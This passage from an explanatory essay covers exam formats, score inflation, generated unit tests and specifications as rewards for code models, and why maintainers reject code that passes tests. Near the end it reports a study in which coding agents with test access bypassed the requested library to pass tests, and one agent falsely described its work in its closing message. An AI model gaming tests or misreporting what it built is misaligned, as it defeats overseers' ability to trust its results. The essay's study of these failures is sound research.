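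Hift argues from evidence like this that medical schools should consider dropping written questions from final exams. He says that what a question presents matters more than how the student answers it. One of his examples describes a young woman with a nosebleed, swollen lymph nodes, a rash and a very low platelet count, and asks which of five treatments is most urgent. Each treatment is reasonable for some similar patient, so the student has to work out what is wrong with this one. But a doctor also has to decide which treatments to consider, which the examiner has already done for the student.

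### Younger pupils, and boys and girls

Schult and Sparfeldt made the same comparison on a much larger scale, using fourth-graders' results from two international surveys, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics and science, with more than 100,000 children in each. In reading, multiple-choice questions gave more precise scores for children near the average, while written questions were more precise for the weakest and strongest readers. Mathematics showed a similar pattern.

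Schult and Sparfeldt also had school grades for several thousand German children in each survey. Scores from either format correlated with grades at about 0.5, and the correlations for the two formats differed by only 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. They note that one reason to expect such small differences is that survey developers often drop questions during trials if they fit poorly with the rest. A written question that measured something quite different from the other questions might never reach the final test.

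The formats can still favor different groups. *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats* (Shear, 2023) examined mathematics and reading results from 35 countries in the 2009, 2012 and 2015 rounds of PISA, a survey of 15-year-olds. After adjusting for overall performance, it found that boys did relatively better on multiple choice and girls on written answers, with a larger difference in reading than in mathematics. In the United States, switching from an all-multiple-choice test to an all-written one could lower boys' scores relative to girls' by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations.

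Shear's data do not show what causes the gap. Studies reviewed by Breuer and colleagues found that men guess more often on multiple-choice tests and women leave more questions blank. If that explains the gap, multiple choice rewards willingness to guess, which is irrelevant to reading. But girls may also write more fluently, in which case the written questions measure writing as well as reading. Either format can measure something irrelevant, which is Messick's second threat, and an examiner can't tell which one to fix from a difference between groups alone. Bridgeman found no interaction between format and gender or ethnicity on the GRE questions, where test-takers only had to write a number.

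### Taking the reward out of guessing

Examiners can make blind guessing unprofitable by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a question has k options, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so its expected score is:

(1/k) × 1 − ((k − 1)/k) × c

Setting this to zero gives c = 1/(k − 1). With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on 20 such questions can expect 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones, for a total of 4 − 16/4 = 0.

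Subtracting the same penalty also estimates how many answers a student knows. If she knows the answers to 60 of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the other 40, she can expect to guess 8 correctly, for 68 right and 32 wrong. Her corrected score is then 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number she knew.

When everyone answers every question, the penalty changes nobody's rank. With R right answers out of N questions and five options, the corrected score is 1.25R − 0.25N, which increases with R. The correction matters only when some students leave blanks, when it keeps a cautious student from falling behind one who fills in every answer at random.

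Deducting a quarter point for each wrong answer doesn't fully remove the advantage of boldness, because few guesses are completely blind. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one-in-three chance of being right, so a guess is worth 1/3 − (2/3)/4, or 1/6 of a point on average. A timid student who leaves that question blank gives up this average gain, though she knows as much as the student who guesses. If many students find a wrong option convincing, a guess is worth less than zero on average.

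Coombs's version gives credit for partial knowledge by having students cross out the options they think are wrong. In the usual scoring with five options, crossing out a wrong option earns one point and crossing out the right one loses four, so crossing out one option at random has an expected score of (4/5) × 1 − (1/5) × 4 = 0. A student who can rule out two options earns two points without guessing about the rest. Developers can use the same arithmetic to set a penalty for wrong answers when they train a model.

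### How a test changes the teaching

The studies so far treat a test as something that measures students without affecting them. Norman Frederiksen, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, argued in *The Real Test Bias* (1984) that a test's influence on teaching matters more. He wrote that cheap, efficient tests replace expensive ones, and that schools then stop teaching the abilities that nobody tests.

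His best example comes from the Second World War, when he worked on tests for the US Navy's schools for gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain a ship's guns. The schools taught mostly from lectures and manuals and gave written tests, and reading tests predicted trainees' grades better than other aptitude tests did. Frederiksen and his colleagues introduced practical tests in which trainees took apart and repaired guns. Most trainees did badly at first. Nobody ordered a change to the course, but trainees wanted practice, instructors brought in guns for them to work on, and performance improved. Mechanical aptitude then became a better predictor of grades, and reading became a worse one.

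John Frederiksen and Allan Collins built this effect into the definition of a good test in *A Systems Approach to Educational Testing* (1989). They call a test "systemically valid" if the changes it causes in teaching help students develop the ability it is meant to measure. By this standard, a test that ranks students perfectly when it is introduced can still be bad. A test with written answers can also fail the standard. In one of their examples, a New York teacher's students did very well on the state geometry exam, which required written proofs, because he had them memorize the dozen proofs that might come up.

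Studies disagree on whether an exam's format changes how individual students prepare. Hift cites a 1971 study by Hakstian in which students who expected an essay exam studied no differently from those who expected another format, and did no better on questions that called for deeper understanding. Some later studies found more memorizing before multiple-choice exams, and others found no difference. Students seem to respond mainly to whether they think an exam will test facts or understanding, and they may misjudge what the examiner intends. Most of these studies cover preparation for a particular exam, so they can't show what happens when a school system spends years preparing for one format.

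Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, has studied that longer process. In 1991 he and his colleagues reported on a school district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test was introduced, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of third-graders, who scored about half a school year below those who had taken it when the district still used it. Much of the apparent progress was specific to the test the schools were preparing for, which Koretz calls "score inflation".

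Both of those tests were multiple choice, so the format alone can't explain the drop. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a demanding test that relied heavily on written answers, and the state rewarded or penalized schools for their results. Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores on this test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years. Over the same period, the state's fourth-grade reading scores hardly changed on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools.

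Richard Phelps, a defender of standardized testing, objects that the 1991 report named neither the district nor the tests, so other researchers cannot check how well the two tests matched in content. He blames inflated scores mainly on lax security, which lets teachers see the questions beforehand. Another objection is that children may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. This is a reasonable doubt about the 1991 result, because the old test had counted when the earlier children took it. The objection is weaker for Kentucky, where the federal test had no consequences in either year, so low effort would have affected both scores. Some of Kentucky's gain may also reflect real learning that the federal test didn't cover, but it would be odd if such a large improvement in reading didn't show up at all on another reading test.

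### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlations between multiple-choice and essay scores can't reveal score inflation. Suppose a school drills its students on multiple-choice questions for a year, and every student gains 10 points on the multiple-choice test but none on the essay. The correlation between the two tests would stay the same, because adding the same number to every score on one test doesn't affect it.

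The students in these studies had also listened to teachers, read books, done homework and written answers of their own, and a student who did more of all this would tend to do better in both formats. Bennett and colleagues similarly suggest that a single ability may have fit their computer science data because a one-year course gives students little opportunity to become good at one kind of question and not the other. Someone who practiced only choosing among options could become good at that without becoming good at writing answers.

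To find out what multiple-choice practice teaches, a researcher would have to train one group on multiple-choice questions and another on written ones, then ask both groups to write. Hift cites a study that comes close, in which answering multiple-choice questions strengthened students' memory as much as answering short written ones. But the study measured students' memory of the material, which essay writers need and multiple choice already tests fairly well, and not whether they could decide what to say or put an argument in order.

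## Generating tests from a description of what is wanted

Multiple choice limits the policy to answers already written down. For some tasks, a developer can instead let the policy produce its own work and test how it behaves. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a checker can run the policy's program on [3, 1, 2] and look for [1, 2, 3]. Two programs with no line in common can both pass, so nobody has to decide whether their code means the same thing. The developer needs a set of tests, called a suite. Writing suites by hand is slow, but language models can write them from a description of the task.

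### What a suite must accept and reject

A unit test usually pairs an input with the output that a correct program would return. A test can also state a property that every correct output must have, which saves working out the output itself. For the description "return the items of the list in ascending order", one such property is that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. But an empty list has no items out of order, so a policy trained on this check alone could earn the full reward by writing a function that always returns an empty list.

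The description also says "the items of the list", so the suite needs a second property: the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Here is what four functions return for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Function | Output | In order? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | [] | yes | no |
| Sorts but drops repeated items | [1, 3] | yes | no |
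| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | no | yes |
| Sorts correctly | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |

Only the correct function now passes both checks, but this depends on the input. If the test had used [1, 3, 3], the function that returns its input unchanged would also have passed.

A test suite can also be too strict. Suppose the task is to sort a list of people by age, and the test compares the output with one stored list. If two people are both 40, a correct program may put them in the reverse of the stored order, and the test will reject it.

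A good test suite accepts correct work and rejects plausible wrong work. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such tests "sound" and "discriminative". Either quality is trivial to achieve alone, since an empty suite accepts every program and a test that always fails rejects every program.

### Training a coder and a test writer together

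In CURE, a method that Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one model learns to write both programs and tests. For each competition problem it writes 16 of each, and every program runs on every test. The problems also come with labelled tests, which the researchers treat as correct. A program earns a point for each labelled test it passes, and counts as correct if it passes them all. The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats the correct programs:

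- if it accepts all of them, it earns the number of wrong programs that it rejects;
- if it rejects any of them, it loses the number of wrong programs that it accepts.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones scores +7. A test that accepts all 16 scores 0, and one that rejects a correct program and accepts 4 wrong ones scores −4.

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler reward that gives a test 1 point for accepting every correct program, even if it also accepts every wrong one. Wrong programs then passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

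The full reward is an estimate of this quantity:

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

Here p is the share of generated tests that are correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. If μ is positive and there are enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong program. In the experiment, a was 0.365 and b was 0.091, so μ would be positive as long as more than about one test in eight was correct. The threshold is this low because b is small, as a wrong program seldom makes exactly the mistake that an incorrect test expects.

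Counting passes tolerates wrong tests much better than requiring a program to pass every test. If 80% of tests are correct, a correct program has only a 3% chance of passing all of a set of 16 (0.8¹⁶). But the calculation assumes that mistakes in programs and tests are unrelated. CURE uses the same model to write both, and a model that misreads a problem may write a wrong program and a wrong test that agree.

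Training improved the generated tests far more than the programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct tests rose from 35.7% to 81.4%, while its share of correct programs rose from 33.5% to 40.5%.

Wang and colleagues then used generated tests as the only reward. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which improved about as much over 150 steps as it did with labelled tests. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who has descriptions but no tests, although the test writer had itself learned from labelled tests. The test writer was also better at programming than the larger model it supervised, solving 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt, compared with 33.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's tests can improve a policy that is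 already as capable as the model.

### Looking for tests that expose a particular mistake

A model that learns to write tests from a fixed set of faulty programs has little left to learn once it can catch them all. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) keeps replacing the faulty programs with harder ones. The model sees a problem and a faulty program and writes one test. It is rewarded if the test's expected output matches that of a known correct solution, and rewarded more if the faulty program also fails the test. GPT-4o-mini writes further solutions to the same problem, and one that passes the new test but fails the human-written suite becomes the next faulty program.

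Li and colleagues collected mistakes that GPT-4o-mini made while attempting to write correct programs. Asking it to plant bugs would have been cheaper, but planted bugs might teach the test-writing model to find faults that real programs don't have. After training, 36.99% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tests were correct and exposed the fault in the program they targeted, compared with 16.24% for an earlier model trained on fixed examples.

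Rewarding a weak model only for tests that are both correct and able to break a given wrong program can leave it with almost nothing to learn from. When Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, nearly every reward was zero for a long time. Their method, Test Cases Scaling, splits the training into two stages. At first, a test earns 1 point if the reference solution produces the test's expected output and the test isn't copied from the examples in the problem. Once about 75% of tests meet that standard, a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. The wrong programs come from the policy's own recent attempts, so the tests keep targeting its current mistakes.

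To measure how useful the tests were, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write several programs for each problem and one test for each program. They then picked the program that passed the most tests:

| Benchmark and model | One program | Best by generated tests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, before training | 14.4 | 18.7 | 4.3 |
| TACO, after training | 24.1 | 35.4 | 11.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, before training | 28.6 | 43.0 | 14.5 |
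| LiveCodeBench, after training | 37.0 | 48.8 | 11.8 |

On TACO, a collection of programming problems that also supplied the training set, the gain from selecting by generated tests more than doubled. On LiveCodeBench the gain shrank, although the final score still rose. It may have shrunk partly because better code has fewer mistakes for the tests to catch.

Test Cases Scaling still needs trusted tests. During training, the policy's programs earn reward only from the dataset's own tests, while the generated tests are used to train the test writer and to choose among finished programs. Both this method and ATGen also need a correct solution to every training problem. A developer who has one can already make tests by running it on new inputs and recording the outputs, so these methods are most useful for producing a test writer that can later work on problems without solutions.

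### Scoring a specification by what it rules out

Tests check a program on a few inputs, whereas a formal specification states what must be true for every input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification sets conditions on a function's input and output, and the verifier tries to prove that the output conditions hold whenever the input conditions do. But an output condition can be too weak to be useful. For example, the condition "true" holds for every program, so it passes verification without ruling out any incorrect programs.

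*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write specifications for finished programs. To test how much a specification rules out, the researchers run the program on some inputs and change the outputs to values it could not have returned. A good specification should reject these incorrect input-output pairs. One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification requires a non-empty list and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every item. A stronger one also covers empty lists and requires the result for a non-empty list to be one of its items.

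| Input | True output | Impossible output | Weak one rejects it? | Stronger one rejects it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | no | yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | no | yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| [] | −1 | 99 | no | no |

A specification that the verifier accepts earns 0.5, plus 0.5 times the share of impossible pairs that it rejects. The weak specification therefore earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. If the reward depended on verification alone, both would earn the same amount, and GRPO would not reinforce one over the other. A specification that is just "true" receives no reward.

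The graded score also works better than checking only whether a specification is at least as strong as a stored one. For a function that searches a list for a name, the stored specification rejected only 2 of 8 impossible pairs. A model trained to match or beat stored specifications wrote one that rejected 5, which was enough for full reward. The model trained with SpecRL's reward wrote one that rejected all 8.

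On a harder set of programs not used in training, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications that passed verification rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%, and the share of impossible pairs they rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. These are large relative gains, but the trained model's specifications still accepted about three quarters of the impossible pairs. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, its specifications rejected more impossible pairs but passed verification less often than before any reinforcement learning. Without that reward, the model is free to write specifications that also exclude the program's actual behavior, which makes it easier to exclude wrong behavior.

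SpecRL also treats whatever the program does as correct. If the function for finding the largest number had a bug that made it ignore the last item, the impossible pairs would come from the faulty outputs, and a specification would have to describe the bug to get a perfect score.

Mathematical proofs have a similar limitation. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express what somebody wanted to know. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. If someone used natural numbers to state a theorem that a budget minus its costs is never negative, the theorem would be true of any budget, and proving it would not show whether the money runs out.

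Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used sets of Lean problems for such defects. Their automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, of which a computer confirmed 398, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Other problems had lost a condition in translation or become easier than the original. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that has a model translate answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 in every 100 answers it accepted were wrong, even though each had a valid proof.

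### Checking instructions and the state of a computer

Programs can also check some requests made in ordinary prose. A few lines of code can check whether a response follows instructions such as "use at most 100 words", "write no commas" or "answer as a table with three columns". The *Tulu 3* training set included constraints like these. AutoIF, which researchers at Alibaba introduced in 2024, has a language model write the instruction, a program that checks it, and test cases that help catch faulty checking programs before training.

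These checks can fail in the same ways as tests of a sorting function. An empty reply satisfies both "at most 100 words" and "no commas". A program that counts bullet points by looking for hyphens will reject a correct list that uses dots. The checks also leave a large coverage gap, since none of them tests whether a letter of complaint would persuade the landlord. A model that learns to obey some constraints may also not obey new ones as well. The Allen Institute for AI released IFBench in 2025 with 58 new checkable constraints, and found that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in earlier tests.

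For an assistant that operates a computer, a checker can ignore what the assistant writes and inspect the files, settings and databases that it leaves behind. In *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's Hy Frontier Team generates such tasks automatically. One model sets up the computer and also produces a reference completion, which is an example of the finished state. Another model writes the checker from the task description, without seeing how the reference completion came about. The team keeps a task only if

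R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference completion) = 1

where R is the checker's verdict. Both conditions are necessary. If R is 1 at the start, an assistant earns the reward for doing nothing. If R is 0 on the reference completion, the checker rejects at least one correct result (or the reference itself is wrong).

These two conditions are not sufficient, because they test the checker on only two of a vast number of possible states. Suppose the task is to save the March sheet of a budget as march.pdf. A checker that only looks for a file with that name gives 0 at the start and 1 on the reference completion, but it would also accept the April sheet saved as march.pdf. A checker that compares the file byte by byte with the reference also meets both conditions, but it would reject a correct file with a different creation time. The two models might also make the same mistake. If both treat a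 two-page sheet as one page, the checker will accept the incomplete reference and reject a complete file.

*UI-Mate* therefore also tests the checker on a plausible but wrong completion, which it should reject, and on a different correct completion, which it should accept. If either verdict is wrong, *UI-Mate* repairs the task and repeats all the checks. In the budget example, the April sheet would expose the checker that looks only at the file name, and a second correct export would expose the byte-by-byte comparison. But this too depends on a person or model thinking of the right alternatives.

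*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) builds programming tasks from real sessions between people and coding assistants, and puts more effort into the incorrect programs that the tests must reject. A generated test suite must pass on the reference program three times, fail on the unmodified code, and reject every deliberately broken variant. The model that writes the tests is not given the broken code. If a variant passes the tests, the model receives only a description of which requirement the variant violates, what triggers the fault and what goes wrong. This discourages tests that detect one particular broken line. But the three criteria involve only one correct program, so a suite could meet them all and still reject other correct solutions.

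### How often suites err

Human-written test suites often accept incorrect solutions. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ later added about a hundred generated tests per exercise. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled solutions from a small coding model before any reinforcement learning and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. All of these failures came from about a third of the exercises.

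Some of these disagreements came from flaws in the added tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 solutions that earned a reward from the original tests during a training run but failed the added tests. Only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as an added test that rejected correct code, an input that the exercise didn't allow, or a time limit. Adding a hundred generated tests catches more wrong programs but also raises the chance of rejecting a correct one.

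Tests written by a model can have far more of these defects. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests for 11 software tasks to catch wrong fixes that the existing tests accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some had simple faults, such as importing a file from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behavior. The sample is small, and a test aimed at one wrong fix is probably harder to write than an ordinary test. A developer who has a reference fix can easily catch these defects by running each test on it.

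In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this leaves undetected. They collected 619 real software problems and 82,579 attempted fixes by coding models, and used the official tests to label each fix right or wrong. Coding agents then wrote a test suite for each problem from its description.

| Model | Fails on the bug and passes the reference fix | Wrong fixes rejected | Right fixes accepted | Problems with no errors |
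|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a very strict standard because a single misjudged fix counts as failure, and the average problem has about 45 correct fixes and 89 wrong ones. The researchers had also removed problems for which models consistently wrote suites that failed on the bug and passed the reference fix. But the averages are poor too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected half of the correct fixes. Used as a reward, the suites would seldom reward wrong work, but they would also fail to reward much of the correct work.

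Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on examples of test writing. They chose the examples by how well the resulting test suites separated correct fixes from incorrect ones. With more of these examples, the share of problems with no errors roughly tripled, and the model also became better at fixing bugs.

Other errors come from the description. One of the 619 problems concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but this test ignored it and so accepted a fix that they reject. It also rejected a fix that they accept, because it required an error message when the list of addresses was empty. The description mentions neither the order nor an empty list, so even a more careful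 test writer would have had to guess, and it is not obvious that the official tests are right.

A fuller description would settle those two questions, but some requirements are hard to write as tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) that a program can behave correctly and still be insecure, slow or difficult to understand. A test can measure speed and try known attacks, but a test that fails when the next programmer can't follow the code is much harder to write. This is one reason a project's maintainers may reject a change that passes every test.

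## Code that passes its tests and code that people would accept

The maintainers of an open-source software project read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. Researchers can measure the coverage gap for code directly by showing maintainers changes that pass the tests and counting how many they would reject.

### How often maintainers refuse code that passes

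For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had project maintainers review models' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark has 500 problems from 12 Python projects, each with tests from the fix that the project merged. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

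The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even allowing for how strictly the maintainers judged human work, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

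Some of the rules favored the models, since the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests. But each model had only one try, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

The maintainers' strictness about small details doesn't explain the gap. They rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When the researchers counted every change that reached that mark as a success, the models' scores were still about half of their test scores.

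An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), looked more closely at what was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers, who were not maintainers of the projects, then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time, so the study can't show that the true rate is near zero. It is more useful for its list of faults:

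| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these faults. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a change that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task. Both projects are large and have strict standards for documentation and style, so the same code might be acceptable in a small private program.

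The maintainers in the 2026 study gave similar reasons. They rejected some changes for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, some for breaking other code, and some for not solving the problem. The last two kinds of change are false accepts, which better tests could catch, while poor style is part of the coverage gap.

### Turning objections into checks

Many of these objections can become checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition built a benchmark this way. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects set 150 tasks and wrote down what would make them refuse a change. The middle column below gives FrontierCode's methods, and the last column gives examples of what they could still miss.

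| Objection | Check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks other code | Run the project's existing tests | Breakage that no existing test covers |
| It lacks useful tests | Run its new tests on the old code, where they must fail | Tests of only the easiest case |
| Its formatting is wrong | Run the project's build and style checks | Neatly formatted but confusing code |
| It changes too much | Limit which files and how many lines may change | A needless change within the limits |
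| It is hard to read or ignores conventions | Have a judge model apply a written criterion | Whatever the criterion omits or the judge misreads |

A test that always fails would also meet the second check, so the new tests must pass on the finished change. For documentation, a program can detect that a function has no description, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether a description is correct and clear.

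Other objections apply to only one change. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and send every warning in the program through it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same today, so a test of behavior would pass, but the maintainers' criteria rule out this approach. If somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, each long warning would be split between the file and the error stream.

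Each criterion is either blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that fails it, or non-blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The person who sets a task checks for false accepts by trying to get a good score with a lazy or incorrect solution, and for false rejects by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. A model can also adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, so that a correct change doesn't fail because it uses a different function name.

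Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this scoring and has 43% more blocking criteria. Some criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one piece of code and a parallel piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Stricter criteria may explain only part of the drop, because the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest of the scores compared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

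The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. It equals the share of changes that clear every blocking criterion, multiplied by the average score of those changes. If those changes average 0.8, about 61% of all changes cleared every blocking criterion. That share can't be lower than 49.1%, because no change scores above 1.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

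OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, mainly because the tests rejected correct code and the models had been trained on some of the answers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution could lack. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. These rates do not apply to the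 whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems that were hard for o3. The roughly 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500.

METR found few such false rejects. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. But they could also reject a working change for its style, whereas OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests and descriptions were fair.

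OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This makes the unfair tests even more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require and pass where a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

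### When the agent can run the tests itself

An agent that can run the tests while it works may focus on passing them and neglect the rest of the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a working data table, a web page grid whose rows users can sort and select. The agents had to rebuild it in Angular, a different programming framework, as a library of parts that other developers could reuse. Both were versions of GitHub Copilot, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

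The researchers had 222 tests of how the table behaves in a browser. A library displays nothing on its own, so the tests ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use it. The tests therefore checked how the table behaved, but not whether that behavior came from a reusable library, as the instructions requested.

Each agent made three attempts in each of three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see which passed, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. The researchers then checked whether the page really used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

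| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Attempts where the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 165 to 189 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests and a warning | 222 each time | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, no warning | 222 each time | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

(The GPT attempt that scored 161 never ran the tests.)

In the seven attempts that bypassed the library, the agent had written at least one of the four features directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. To confirm that a version was unused, the researchers replaced its code with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a Claude attempt whose page used its library, 12 of the 29 failed. Another GPT attempt contained no library, only one 1,758-line file, though the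 agent's closing message described a set of standalone table components.

These results come from 18 attempts at one task, and the demonstration page made it unusually easy to pass the tests without following the instructions. Access to the tests still helped Claude build more complete libraries. In all three attempts with both the tests and the warning, it passed all 222 tests and built a library that the page actually used. Without access to the tests, it built genuine libraries, but they lacked between 33 and 57 of the tested behaviors.

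### Whether the missing checks run out

A developer could try to close the gap by adding a check for each objection. The bypassed library looks like a good candidate, because Ma and colleagues detected it mechanically, and their method could become part of the score. But they also noticed smaller losses. Without the tests, every Claude attempt included the file that other developers need to install the library, along with 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. With the tests, none of the six Claude attempts included the install file or any of the agent's own tests, even in the four where the page used the library throughout. After adding a check for the bypassed library, the developer would next have to check for these files.

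Both of those would be easy to add and useful for almost any library, as would style checks and running a project's existing tests. Criteria like the one for LOG_WARNING take much more work, because each applies to a single change and somebody who knows the project has to think of it. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the original 150. That much work is feasible for a benchmark, but a training set may need thousands of tasks. Language models could write the criteria with less human work, though the tests they write are often defective.

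A maintainer's judgment is also only a proxy for good code, although a much better one than a set of tests. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged, perhaps because reviewers differ or because standards have changed. Maintainers also overlook things. Cognition often found unhandled cases when it audited solutions taken from the projects, and one of its agents found a security vulnerability in merged code.

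General checks could probably close much of the gap, since missing tests, missing documentation and bad formatting were so common in METR's first study. But each new task is likely to raise objections specific to that change. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that meets their criteria. Repeating METR's blind review on such changes would test this claim. If maintainers accepted them about as often as they accepted human fixes (68% of the time), further checks would catch little.

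### Whether training on tests causes the gap

A model that had never gone through reinforcement learning could also write working code without documentation. Its changes would pass the tests and maintainers would reject them, as in METR's studies. Those studies therefore show that test results overstate how much code people would accept, but they do not show that training on tests made the code worse.

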